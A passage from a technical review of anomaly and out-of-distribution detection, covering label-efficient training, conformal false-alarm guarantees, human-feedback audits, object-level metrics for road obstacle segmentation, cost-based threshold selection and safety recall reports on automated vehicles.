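With five faulty examples, the support vector machine can do worse than guessing. On this problem, methods that train on healthy cases alone were best with up to 30 faulty examples, and methods that combine both approaches were best with 40 or more. On an easier problem with two measurements, the change came somewhere between 25 and 50 faulty examples. In the table, the number of healthy examples grows along with the number of faulty ones, but in further simulations extra healthy examples made little difference.

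A few faulty examples are also a poor basis for choosing a detector. With five faulty examples, the detector that looked best in cross-validation could have a test AUROC 13 percentage points below its validation AUROC on the harder problem, and 48 points below on the easier one. With 50, the drops were at most about 2 and 4 points, respectively. The validation miss rate was even less reliable than the validation AUROC.

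These simulations favour methods that use labels, because the faults in the test data follow the same distribution as those in training. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the distributions differ. Its benchmark, WSADBench, covers 36 methods and 61 datasets. With labels for 1% of the anomalies in the training data, DevNet, a network designed for scarce labels, had an average precision of 0.555 on tabular data, compared with a median of 0.365 for methods without labels.

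Yao, Hou and colleagues then trained the detectors on obvious kinds of anomaly and tested them on a mixture of these and subtler, unseen kinds. DevNet and similar methods did best when the test contained only known kinds, but fell behind general-purpose classifiers as the share of unseen kinds grew. On a dataset of metal nuts, DevNet gave high scores to the known defects and scores near zero to the unseen ones. LimiX, a general model pretrained on many tables, detected both. Similarly, training a detector on twenty labelled stuffed toys and tree stumps could lower the score it gives a sleigh.

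### Labels with a false-alarm guarantee

Conformal p-values let a team train on labelled outliers without risking extra false alarms, because their guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds whatever method produced the scores. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) point out in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* that only the normal data have to be exchangeable. The labelled outliers can be old, unrepresentative or hand-picked, and this will reduce only recall.

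The obvious approach is to train a classifier on the outliers and some of the normal data, then rank its scores among the rest of the normal data. But such a classifier can separate new outliers less well than a method trained on normal data alone, especially when labelled outliers are few and the inputs have many features. Liang and colleagues therefore compute two numbers for each new input:

- u₀, the ordinary conformal p-value, which is low if the input looks unusual for normal data;
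- u₁, a similar value calculated from labelled outliers, which is low if the input looks unusual for those outliers.

They combine the two, for instance as the ratio u₀/u₁, where a low ratio suggests an outlier. The ratio isn't a valid p-value, so they rank it among the ratios of normal calibration inputs, which restores the false-alarm guarantee.

Suppose a sleigh and an odd patch of road both have a u₀ of 0.03. If the sleigh resembles the labelled outliers and has a u₁ of 0.60, its ratio u₀/u₁ is 0.05. If the road patch doesn't resemble them and has a u₁ of 0.02, its ratio is 1.5. The sleigh now ranks as far more suspicious. But a kangaroo that resembles neither the normal data nor the labelled outliers could get the same two values as the road patch. The labels would then make the system less likely to detect the kangaroo, and the false-alarm rate wouldn't reveal the problem because it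 wouldn't change.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on images with 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled outliers. They compared it with two oracles that used the true labels to pick the best model. One chose among models trained only on normal data, and the other chose among classifiers trained on both normal data and outliers. The method often came close to the better oracle and sometimes beat both. It can also choose among many models automatically while keeping its guarantee. Trying several models and keeping the one that flags the most inputs would inflate the false-alarm rate.

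Controlling the share of false alarms in a batch is harder. The proof by Bates and colleagues for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't apply directly, because the new p-values depend on one another in a more complicated way. Liang and colleagues add a correction for this dependence.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, take a different route, which also uses information about where or when outliers tend to occur. Their method accepts scores trained on normal data alone, with labelled outliers, or with unlabelled data. It pairs every test input with a held-out normal input and divides both p-values by the same weight, which is larger where outliers seem more common. If the test input is normal, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the lower value. The number of pairs won by the held-out input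 therefore estimates the number of false alarms:

estimated share of false alarms at t = (1 + pairs won by the held-out input with a value up to t) / (pairs won by the test input with a value up to t)

This method works well in a factory where one faulty machine produces a cluster of defects, but poorly for isolated outliers, because the 1 in the numerator means a limit of 10% requires at least ten alarms in the batch. A batch with one sleigh and no other suspicious frames would produce no alarm. The method also needs as many extra normal inputs as there are inputs to test.

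### Buying labels during operation

A team that starts with too few labels can collect more while the detector runs. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, designed a system that uses such labels to limit the miss rate, which they call the "false positive rate". With a limit of 5%, the system works as follows:

1. At first, a person labels every input.
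2. The system uses the outliers found so far to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold, and adds a margin for chance.
3. It picks the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is no more than 5%.
4. From then on, a person reviews every alarm and a random 20% of the inputs that raised none. The system updates the threshold as new labels arrive.

The random audit in the fourth step corrects the bias that comes from reviewing alarms alone. An outlier that raised an alarm counts once. An outlier found in the audit counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, because on average it stands for itself and four others that nobody reviewed. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, a follow-up, write the estimate as

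estimated miss rate at θ = (weight of labelled outliers scoring θ or less) / (weight of all labelled outliers)

The earlier fleet passes 100 unknown objects and raises an alarm for 60. An audit of 20% finds about 8 of the 40 missed objects. Unweighted, these give a miss rate of 8/68, or 12%, but counting each audited miss five times gives the correct rate of 40/100. The estimate still depends on chance, since an audit that found 5 missed objects would give 29%, and one that found 11 would give 48%. The audit also supplies outliers with scores below the current threshold, so the team can work out what a lower threshold would catch.

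The margin has to hold for every threshold and at every moment, because the system checks again after each new label and would otherwise eventually be misled by a lucky run. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that this one does:

margin = √( (3c/N) × [2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ)] )

N is the number of labelled outliers, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. The factor c is 1 while a person reviews everything and rises as more of the outliers come from audits. With 100 candidate thresholds and a 20% risk of failure, reducing the margin to 5 percentage points takes about 14,000 labelled outliers.

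The paper's experiments instead use a smaller margin, with constants tuned on simulated coin tosses. The system found its first usable threshold after 1,770 inputs when 20% were outliers, and after 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both counts include about 354 outliers, six times the 59 needed for a single test of a fixed threshold. If one frame in 10,000 showed an unknown object, people would have to label about 3.5 million frames before the detector could let any pass unreviewed.

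When outliers made up 20% of the stream, the system missed no more than 5% of them on standard image datasets. When thresholds were instead set to pass 95% of normal images, they missed between 60% and 96% of outliers on the same benchmark. A version of the system without the margin exceeded the 5% limit.

At a given threshold, a change in the outliers affects the miss rate, whereas drift in the normal data can change only the number of false alarms. When Vishwakarma and colleagues switched to outliers that were harder to detect, the miss rate stayed above 5% until enough new labels had arrived. Estimating from only the most recent outliers shortened this period, but the smaller sample needed a wider margin, which led to more unnecessary reviews.

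ASAT also retrains the anomaly score on the outliers found so far. When it started from the energy score, it eventually let over 40% more normal images pass without review than the version with a fixed score, while still missing at most 5% of outliers. But when the outliers changed, its miss rate rose further above the limit, because the score had specialised in the earlier kinds. ASAT's proof covers a version that estimates misses only from outliers collected after the latest retraining. The experiments used all the outliers collected, including earlier ones, and a tuned margin, so they don't test the proved guarantee.

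### A small audit

Auditing 20% of the inputs without an alarm is feasible for a few thousand medical scans but not for a fleet's video. Suppose a fleet records a million frames, 100 of which show an unknown object. The detector raises an alarm for 60 of these and for 1,000 normal frames. At one minute per frame, a reviewer needs about 18 hours to check the alarms. The team then spends another 83 hours on a random 5,000 of the 998,940 remaining frames. These contain 40 misses, so the audit finds 0.2 on average, and each one it finds counts about 200 times:

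| Misses found | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 200 | 23% |
| 2 | 2% | 400 | 13% |

True recall is 60%. The estimated number of misses is correct on average, but no single audit gives an estimate close to the true number. An audit that finds no misses is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as about 600 missed frames, so it can only show that recall is at least 9%.

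The team can do better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold and weighting each miss found by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring frames without an alarm contain 30 of the 40 misses. Reviewing 4,000 of them finds about six, each with a weight of 5. The other 1,000 reviews go to the remaining 978,940 frames and have a 99% chance of finding none of the other ten misses. For the same amount of work, the typical estimate of recall is then 60/90, or 67%.

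That estimate leaves out the unknown objects that score like ordinary road. The 1,000 reviews in the low-scoring group are too few to rule out 2,900 frames with such objects at 95% confidence, so the guaranteed recall is still very low.

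## Turning pixel scores into object alarms

A road detector may score two million pixels in a frame, but the car makes one decision, whether to brake. Calibration controls the error rate for whichever unit supplies the scores. If that unit is a pixel, the error rate is a poor measure of how often the car will brake unnecessarily or how many objects it will miss.

### Pixel rates and object rates

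Suppose one normal pixel in a million scores above the threshold, and the road fills 780,000 pixels of each frame, the average for the benchmark's obstacle images. A frame then has 0.78 false pixels on average. If false pixels occurred independently, 54% of frames would contain at least one. But neighbouring pixels often show the same crack or puddle, and the network computes their scores from overlapping parts of the image, so they tend to cross the threshold together. If false pixels came in patches of 780, only one frame in 1,000 would contain any. At 10 frames a second, there would still be 36 false patches an hour, any of which could stop the car.

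Recall has a similar problem, because large objects supply most of the pixels. The obstacles in Chan and colleagues' images range from 18 to 77,435 pixels. A detector that found one obstacle of the largest size and missed 200 of the smallest would find 96% of the obstacle pixels but only one of the 201 obstacles. In *UGainS*, Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues (2023) sorted the 188 objects in a relabelled part of LostAndFound by size. Finding only the 25 largest gives an average precision of 69% at the pixel level but 14% at the object level.

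Scoring detectors by component instead of by pixel can reverse their ranking. In Rai and colleagues' tests on LostAndFound videos, RbA had a higher pixel average precision than EAM (43% versus 7.3%) but a lower component F1 (7.5% versus 46.7%).

### How the benchmark counts objects

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* defines a component as a connected group of pixels, where diagonal neighbours count as connected. It uses two measures of overlap. The first, sIoU, applies to each real obstacle:

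sIoU = flagged pixels on the obstacle / (all pixels of the obstacle and of every predicted component touching it, minus pixels on other obstacles)

The second, PPV or component-wise precision, applies to each predicted component:

PPV = pixels of the component that lie on obstacles / all pixels of the component

An obstacle counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ, and a predicted component counts as false if its PPV is τ or less. Component recall is the share of obstacles found.

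In a made-up example, a sleigh covers 1,000 pixels and a tree stump beside it covers 400. The detector draws one blob over both, covering 800 pixels of the sleigh, 300 of the stump and 100 of the road. The sleigh's sIoU is 800/1,100, or 73%, and the stump's is 300/500, or 60%. The blob's PPV is 1,100/1,200, or 92%. The detector also flags some wet leaves and misses a small toy. With τ at 50%, it finds two obstacles, misses one and produces one false component. Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and F1 is 4/(4 + 1 + 1), also 67%. Under ordinary IoU, which doesn't exclude the sleigh's pixels, the stump would score only 23% and count as missed.

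The benchmark's main score averages F1 over eleven values of τ from 25% to 75%. Maximized entropy, the best detector of 2021, found 65% of the obstacles with τ at 25%, but only 54% at 50% and 36% at 75%.

These rules are better suited to comparing outlines than to deciding whether to brake. If a blob covers the whole sleigh and 1,500 pixels of road around it, both sIoU and PPV are 40%. With τ at 50%, the benchmark counts this as both a miss and a false alarm, although the car would have braked for a real obstacle. Chan and colleagues also counted obstacles on which a detector flagged no pixels, which is closer to what a driver would call a miss. Most of these obstacles were small.

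### Settings between the score map and the alarm

Thresholding the scores is only the first step towards an alarm. Each later step has settings of its own:

| Step | Setting | Risk if too low | Risk if too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold the scores | Score θ | False patches | Missing or broken-up objects |
| Group pixels into components | Largest gap to bridge | One object becomes several | Separate patches merge |
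| Remove small components | Minimum number of pixels | Specks raise alarms | Distant objects disappear |
| Confirm over several frames | Overlap h and number of frames m | Brief false patches get through | Late or missing alarms |

On the cleaned LostAndFound images, the size filter cut maximized entropy's false components from 2,813 to 598 and added only three misses among 1,709 obstacles. But the smallest obstacle in Chan and colleagues' own images has 18 pixels and their limit is 50, so the filter would delete even a perfect outline of it. The filter also limits how far away an object can be detected. An object that covers 800 pixels at 25 metres covers 50 at 100 metres, and the filter removes it beyond that distance.

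Even at the oracle threshold, the filter left 158 false components in the 327 obstacle images, which would be about five a second at 10 frames a second.

Confirming a detection over several frames filters out false patches that flicker, because a real object stays put. *Track Any Anomalous Object*, a 2025 method for finding anomalies in video, keeps a box's label if the box overlaps earlier ones by more than a threshold h for at least m frames. If 1% of frames had a false patch and frames were independent, three in a row would occur once in a million. If a false patch instead has a 90% chance of persisting into the next frame, the figure is 0.8%, barely below the 1% without confirmation. Waiting for ten frames at 10 frames a second also delays the alarm by 0.9 seconds, in which time a car at 108 km/h travels 27 metres.

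Detections of real obstacles also flicker from frame to frame. Rai and colleagues took the pixels that an obstacle occupies throughout a clip and measured the share that the detector flags in every frame. A detector that flagged everything would score 100%, so they took the harmonic mean of this share and the same measure for the background. The best detector on LostAndFound had a combined score of 54%. If its background score was close to 100%, only about 37% of those obstacle pixels stayed flagged throughout, so a strict overlap rule could reject real obstacles along with false patches.

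Some systems also filter by meaning. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* looks for gaps in the region the network recognises as road, then uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to discard gaps containing something plausible for a street. This needs no retraining or outliers. But if CLIP mistakes the sleigh for a bicycle, the filter could remove a correct detection, and calibrating the threshold on the raw scores does not account for such errors.

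### Three methods without a hand-set threshold

Several recent methods use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines whatever object a point or box indicates. UGainS still applies a threshold to RbA's pixel scores, then picks 50 widely spaced points among the flagged pixels and uses SAM to draw an outline at each. Only 72% of the objects received a point. Average precision over objects was 29.8% with 50 points and 24.4% with 300, so the number of points also needs tuning.

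**S2M** replaces the pixel threshold with a learned step. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object*, feed the whole score map to Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, which draws boxes around suspicious regions. SAM then outlines the object in each box. The scores come from an existing detector, RPL. The table compares S2M with RPL by IoU, the number of correctly flagged pixels divided by the number that are flagged, labelled as outliers or both:

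| Test images | RPL with its best threshold | S2M with all its boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 36.5% | 70.0% |
| Fishyscapes, LostAndFound | 15.8% | 30.5% |
| Benchmark anomaly images | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Benchmark obstacle images | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| Internet photographs of road hazards | 51.0% | 58.5% |

RPL had the advantage of a threshold tuned on the labels, so these gains are good evidence that boxes and outlines beat thresholded pixels, though the two benchmark rows use only the benchmark's small public validation sets. Zhao and colleagues also report a mean F1 of 65.0% against RPL's 5.7% on the obstacle images. This is much weaker evidence because the mean is taken over thresholds spaced evenly across each method's score range, so merely rescaling RPL's scores would change its 5.7%.

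S2M still depends on a confidence cut-off, because Faster R-CNN gives every box a confidence and somebody must decide how low is too low. Zhao and colleagues use all the boxes "produced" but don't specify the cut-off. The detector learned what to box from COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes images, so its decisions depend partly on these proxy outliers. They also depend on real labels, because training added random noise to the scores, and the chosen level, 1%, was the one that worked best overall on the test datasets. With 3% noise, IoU on the obstacle images was 56.5%. S2M fails on tiny or translucent objects when the score map contains nothing for the box detector to detect.

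**Segment-level detection** doesn't use a pixel score map. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) uses SAM to divide the road area into segments and describes each one by 2,048 numbers. It compares each segment with 10,000 reference segments of free road and 10,000 of obstacles. In the best version, the system raises an alarm if the segment's average similarity to its five nearest obstacle references is at least as high as its average similarity to its five nearest road references.

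This version reached a component F1 of 78.4% on the benchmark's obstacle images, compared with 77.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On LostAndFound, the scores were 72.6% and 61.8%. Nearly all its alarms on LostAndFound were correct, with an average PPV of 95.9%. But SAM starts from a regular grid of points and can miss small obstacles that lie between them. More than 5% of the LostAndFound obstacles never became separate segments, so FPR95 is undefined for this method.

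The cut-off here, a ratio of 1, is a choice, even though it looks natural. If the ratio compared exact probability densities and one segment in 10,000 contained an obstacle, a cut-off of 1 would minimise the expected loss only if a miss were 9,999 times as harmful as a false alarm. The ratio here compares similarities, so its cut-off can't be interpreted this way. Adding obstacle references can only raise a segment's similarity to its nearest ones, so a larger collection produces more alarms at the same cut-off. The method also needs labelled obstacle recordings, which were made here with a test vehicle and which most teams lack.

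**OoDDINO** (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sets thresholds by region. It adapts Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, to draw boxes around likely anomalies. Two small networks then use the pixel scores to predict one threshold for inside the boxes and another for outside. A pixel inside a box can therefore raise an alarm at a score that would be too low elsewhere.

Adding this to RbA raised component F1 on the obstacle images from 60.9% to 89.9% and cut FPR95 from 0.5% to 0.05%. On the anomaly images, F1 rose from 46.8% to 54.9%, but average precision fell from 90.9% to 85.6%. The learned thresholds matter because the boxes are unreliable. When Liu and colleagues used an unadapted Grounding DINO with RPL and treated everything outside the boxes as normal, FPR95 on the obstacle images rose from 0.09% to 15.3%. With learned thresholds, it was 0.08%.

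As in S2M, the networks learned their thresholds from synthetic outliers, and the final decision applies a cutoff of 0.5 to a probability. Two other constants are set by hand. One fixes the range of the rescaled scores, and the value Liu and colleagues chose gave the best results on the internet photographs they also used for testing. The rescaling also subtracts each region's average score, which should help when rain raises every score by the same amount but does not give a known false-alarm rate.

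All three methods improve the outlines and remove the need for a user to pick a pixel threshold. The decision instead depends on a box confidence, a similarity ratio or a pair of learned thresholds. None of the papers reports how often its system would raise an alarm on an ordinary drive.

### Calibrating the alarm itself

An engineer can measure that rate by running the complete system on normal recordings and reducing each frame to one alarm score. For S2M this could be the highest box confidence in the frame, and for the segment method the highest ratio. For a pixel detector with a size filter, it is the highest threshold that still leaves a component large enough to pass the filter, say 50 pixels. A threshold set on these frame scores accounts for the dependence between pixels.

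The method for combining a frame's pixel scores should suit the size of the objects. *Panda* (2026), a detector for magnetic resonance images, uses the share of high-scoring pixels instead of the highest pixel score, which is sensitive to noise. It marks pixels that score above the 95th percentile of healthy pixels and raises an alarm if their share of the image exceeds the 95th percentile for healthy images. This suits widespread changes but not small road obstacles. About 5% of the pixels in a normal road frame would be marked, and the average obstacle in the benchmark covers 0.1% of the image, so it would hardly change the share.

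Limiting false alarms per frame requires a higher threshold than limiting them per patch. Suppose a frame has 8,192 independent patches, as many as PixOOD uses, and normal scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 gives false alarms on 5% of patches, but limiting false alarms to 5% of frames requires a threshold of 4.37. If the scores of a sleigh's patches are centred on 4 with the same spread, the higher threshold reduces the chance of detecting a given patch from 99% to 36%. The sleigh is more likely to be detected because it covers several patches, but a small or distant object may cover only one.

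Because frames from one drive are not independent, calibration may have to treat each drive as one unit, represented by its highest alarm score. Deng adds that the scoring process must stay fixed after calibration. With the tolerance limit described earlier, 299 drives are enough to claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of drives have a false alarm. If each drive lasts an hour, that is roughly one false alarm per 100 hours. One random frame from each of the same drives would only be enough to limit false alarms to 1% of frames, which at 10 frames a second could mean one every ten seconds.

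With only 299 drives, the highest score sets the threshold, so one odd drive can make the detector much less sensitive. That drive may contain a real unknown object. If a car travels at 50 km/h and encounters one such object per 100,000 km, the chance of encountering at least one in 299 hours is 14%, so a person should look at the highest-scoring clips. With 473 drives, the engineer can use the second-highest score instead, and with 628 the third-highest.

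Choosing the size limit and the confirmation rule also requires data. If a team tries 20 combinations of settings on the same drives and keeps whichever gives the lowest threshold, the 95% confidence no longer holds. The team can either choose the settings on separate drives or divide the permitted 5% risk among the 20 combinations, which raises the minimum from 299 drives to 597.

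## What evidence a deployment needs

Calibrating on whole drives shows roughly how often a car will raise a false alarm. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how the car responds to an alarm, how often it meets an unknown object and how much harm missing one causes.

### Putting a cost on both errors

The loss formula used earlier to compare detectors can also choose a threshold. Let π again be the share of inputs that contain an outlier, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the extra cost of missing an outlier instead of catching it. Lowering the threshold slightly catches a few more outliers and adds a few false alarms. The cost is lowest where these two effects cancel out, at the score θ for which

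p(θ given outlier) / p(θ given normal) = (1 − π) × F / (π × M)

This assumes that the ratio on the left rises with the score, as it does for two bell curves of equal width when the outliers' curve has the higher mean.

Suppose a car produces one alarm score per kilometre, and one kilometre in 100,000 contains an unknown object. Scores follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for normal kilometres and on 4 for those with an unknown object. Braking hard for nothing carries an average loss of 1 unit. A miss carries an average loss of 1,000, taken over objects that do no damage and objects that cause a serious crash. The best threshold is then 3.15, the score at which the likelihood ratio of unknown to normal is about 100. Over 100,000 km, the car on average brakes needlessly 81 times and meets one unknown object, which it has a 19.8% chance of missing. The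 expected loss is 81 + 198 = 279 units, compared with 1,000 for a car without a detector.

A gentler response makes false alarms less harmful but detections less useful. If the car only eases off the accelerator, the loss from a false alarm might be 0.01 units. But if easing off prevents only half the damage, M falls to 500. The best threshold drops to 2.17, and the expected loss rises to 532 units, of which 483 come from objects that the car detects but doesn't slow down enough for.

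Needless braking can injure people. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated hard braking by Zoox robotaxis and found that the cars had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. In March 2025 Zoox filed a safety recall, writing that its software might have wrongly anticipated collisions and braked too hard.

Factories can usually measure these costs more easily. Suppose one part in 1,000 is faulty, a faulty part that reaches a customer costs $200 more than one caught at inspection, and re-inspecting a good part costs $2. In Deng's tests on printed car parts, DINOv2 under LSM-2 lighting had a false-alarm rate of 6.8% and caught 70.7% of the point defects. At those rates, 10,000 parts would produce about 679 false alarms costing $1,359, and the seven or so faults caught would save $1,414, for a net saving of only about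 $55.

PatchCore under the same lighting had almost the same false-alarm rate but a recall of 26.3%, so it would cost $1,339 and save $526. If one part in 100 were faulty, it would save $5,260 for about the same cost. Deng considers his 10% false-alarm target suitable for benchmarks or for screening before a human check, but does not generally recommend it for production.

### When the frequency or the recall is uncertain

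The road example assumed a known frequency of unknown objects, which a developer rarely has. Changing only that frequency gives these results:

| Unknown objects | Best threshold | False alarms per 100,000 km | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 km | 2.58 | 500 | 92% |
| 1 per 100,000 km | 3.15 | 81 | 80% |
| 1 per 1,000,000 km | 3.73 | 10 | 61% |

A tenfold change in the cost of a miss would move the threshold just as far, because the formula depends on the product of the two.

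If a developer considers all three frequencies equally likely, the correct input is their average, 3.7 objects per 100,000 km, because the loss from misses is proportional to the frequency. The best threshold is then 2.82, which gives 237 false alarms per 100,000 km, almost three times as many as in the middle row. The threshold is lower than in the middle row because underestimating the frequency would increase the loss far more than overestimating it.

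An engineer who is unsure how unknown objects score could choose almost the right threshold and still have a nearly useless detector. If the objects' scores were centred on 2 instead of 4, the best threshold would move only from 3.15 to 3.30. But recall at 3.15 would be 12% instead of 80%, and the expected cost would be 956 units, hardly better than having no detector.

The same costs give the lowest recall at which a detector is worth using:

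minimum recall = (1 − π) × F × false-alarm rate / (π × M)

At the threshold of 3.15, the minimum recall is 8%, and even a small test could confirm that a detector meets it. If unknown objects appear only once per million kilometres, the minimum is 81%, slightly more than this detector achieves, so it would be better to switch it off. Meeting the minimum doesn't make a car safe, because a detector with a recall of 10% might be worth having but would still miss nine out of ten unknown objects.

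### Standards and regulators

Standards bodies and regulators also have a say in how much remaining risk is acceptable. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had found most methods in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, unsuitable for neural networks. It gives this as part of the reason for ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality, which covers hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, was still in preparation when the paper was written.

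Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image, so engineers can't verify a network against a complete specification. Henriksson and colleagues show how a numerical requirement could work instead. They require at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage, which are assumed figures rather than limits taken from a standard. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels for which the system accepts the network's answer. Risk is one minus the IoU between the accepted answers and the labels.

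They tested three networks trained on Cityscapes. The system rejected a pixel if its class outputs were too far, in Mahalanobis distance, from those of correctly classified training pixels. The table shows the coverage at which each network met the risk limit:

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
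| KITTI-360, validation set (Karlsruhe) | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-eastern Germany) | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

All three networks met both requirements on Cityscapes, two did on the KITTI-360 validation set, and none did on the other two datasets. Henriksson and colleagues point to differences in cameras and labelling. Distance from the training cities can't be the whole explanation, because A2D2 also comes from Germany.

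The networks failed even though the test conditions favoured them. For each image, the candidate thresholds ran from that image's lowest distance to its highest, which Henriksson and colleagues call infeasible in a running car. The networks are now old, and the experiment measured errors on familiar classes rather than recall for unknown objects.

Industrial inspection has an established standard for analysing hit-or-miss detection data, ASTM E2862, which Deng cites. Hit-or-miss studies fix a threshold, record whether the system detects each flaw, and report how the chance of detection depends on properties such as size. In Deng's own statistical model, increasing the logarithm of a defect's area by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of an alarm by about seven. The 95% interval is wide, from 3 to 18, but the result shows that overall recall can depend heavily on the mix of defect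 sizes in the test. The equivalent for a road detector would be recall by object height and distance.

In the United States, a 2021 NHTSA order requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary framework for evaluating such vehicles. The agency's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) asked for comments on interim guidance for exemptions that would allow commercial deployment.

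### What automated vehicles have hit

The crash reports show that collisions with objects are a real problem. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed reports from July 2021 to June 2025, including 1,437 crashes of light vehicles. In 144 of these, the automated vehicle drove forward into something other than moving traffic, and 111 of the 144 involved stationary or miscellaneous objects rather than pedestrians, animals or parked vehicles. The objects included debris, chains and automatic gate arms, and in one case debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire. The figures don't include mileage, so they give no crash rate, and they don't show whether the vehicle had detected the object it hit.

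Safety-recall filings give more detail about causes. In several cases the car had detected the hazard but responded badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that recognised potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20, 2026, and drove on at reduced speed. A lower detection threshold would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water.

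In Phoenix in December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. Although a pickup is a familiar object, this one was moving in an unfamiliar way, and Waymo explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

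Another Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a crash. These include a map with no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and a perception system that gave the pole a "low damage score". Waymo doesn't define this score, but the name suggests that it estimates the harm from hitting an object, not how unfamiliar the object looks.

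Zoox has reported failures of both detection and classification. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox warned that a stopped car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, it listed mislabelled double-parked vehicles as one of several causes of needless lane crossings.

For other incidents, the published explanation does not establish which type of failure occurred. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to either the way the car detected the object or the way it responded. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes some of these entries to unrecognised closure signs,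 and others to failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

Sixteen crashes involving cars from Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer, led NHTSA to open an investigation in May 2026. In some, the cars hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane (NHTSA, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026). Avride's report on its August safety recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), covers unsafe sideways manoeuvres and doesn't explain why the cars hit those objects.

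The closest case to a failed anomaly detector is a monitor in Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD. The monitor should detect when glare or something in the air, such as dust, has degraded the camera's view, and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that an updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. Other crashes may have gone unidentified because of limits in Tesla's data and labelling.

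A missed chain or a late warning could result from a threshold set too high, a low anomaly score, a tracking error or a poor choice by the planning software. In Waymo's five filings, the field for the cause is empty or marked as not reported, and no alarm threshold is mentioned, so there is no basis for blaming a threshold for any of those incidents.

### From a fixed threshold to live operation

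A team should set the threshold and every other step between the camera and the alarm before anyone sees the test results. Deng did this for his second dataset, of magnetic tiles, choosing the calibration set-up and the criterion for success in advance. He also identifies the analyses he added after seeing the main results, so readers know which checks those results could have influenced.

The calibration and test recordings should come from the roads where the car will drive, since the drift results and Henriksson and colleagues' tests both show that performance can transfer poorly. The team can then run the detector silently, letting it process live video and log its alarms while a human or an existing system drives the car. This exposes the detector to dirty lenses, unusual weather and hardware faults that a curated dataset may lack.

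Suppose a fleet logs five false alarms in 10,000 hours of silent running. The observed rate is one per 2,000 hours, but the 95% upper limit is about one per 950 hours, assuming the alarms are independent. A team that has promised at most one per 1,000 hours would need to log more hours. Silent running can't show whether the driver behind would stop in time after a false alarm. Finding missed objects also requires someone to review video from periods when no alarm was raised.

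The next stage is usually to let the system control the car with a person ready to take over, but this is a limited safeguard. An operator was in the driver's seat during all 16 Avride crashes, and the company acknowledged that its cars' sideways manoeuvres could leave the operator too little time to react.

Once the system is live, a sudden rise in alarms can reveal drift. In the cost example, a fleet covering 20,000 km a day would raise about 16 alarms a day. If alarms are independent, more than 28 in a day should happen by chance only about once a year, so a count above 28 would be a reasonable trigger for a review.

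A loss of recall is much harder to notice. This fleet meets one unknown object every five days on average. If the detector missed every unknown object, alarms would fall only from 16.4 to 16.3 a day on average. The team needs a separate check, such as a test object at the depot exit that all 100 cars pass each morning. This would reveal a blocked lens or a faulty update, but it would show little about recall on sleighs.

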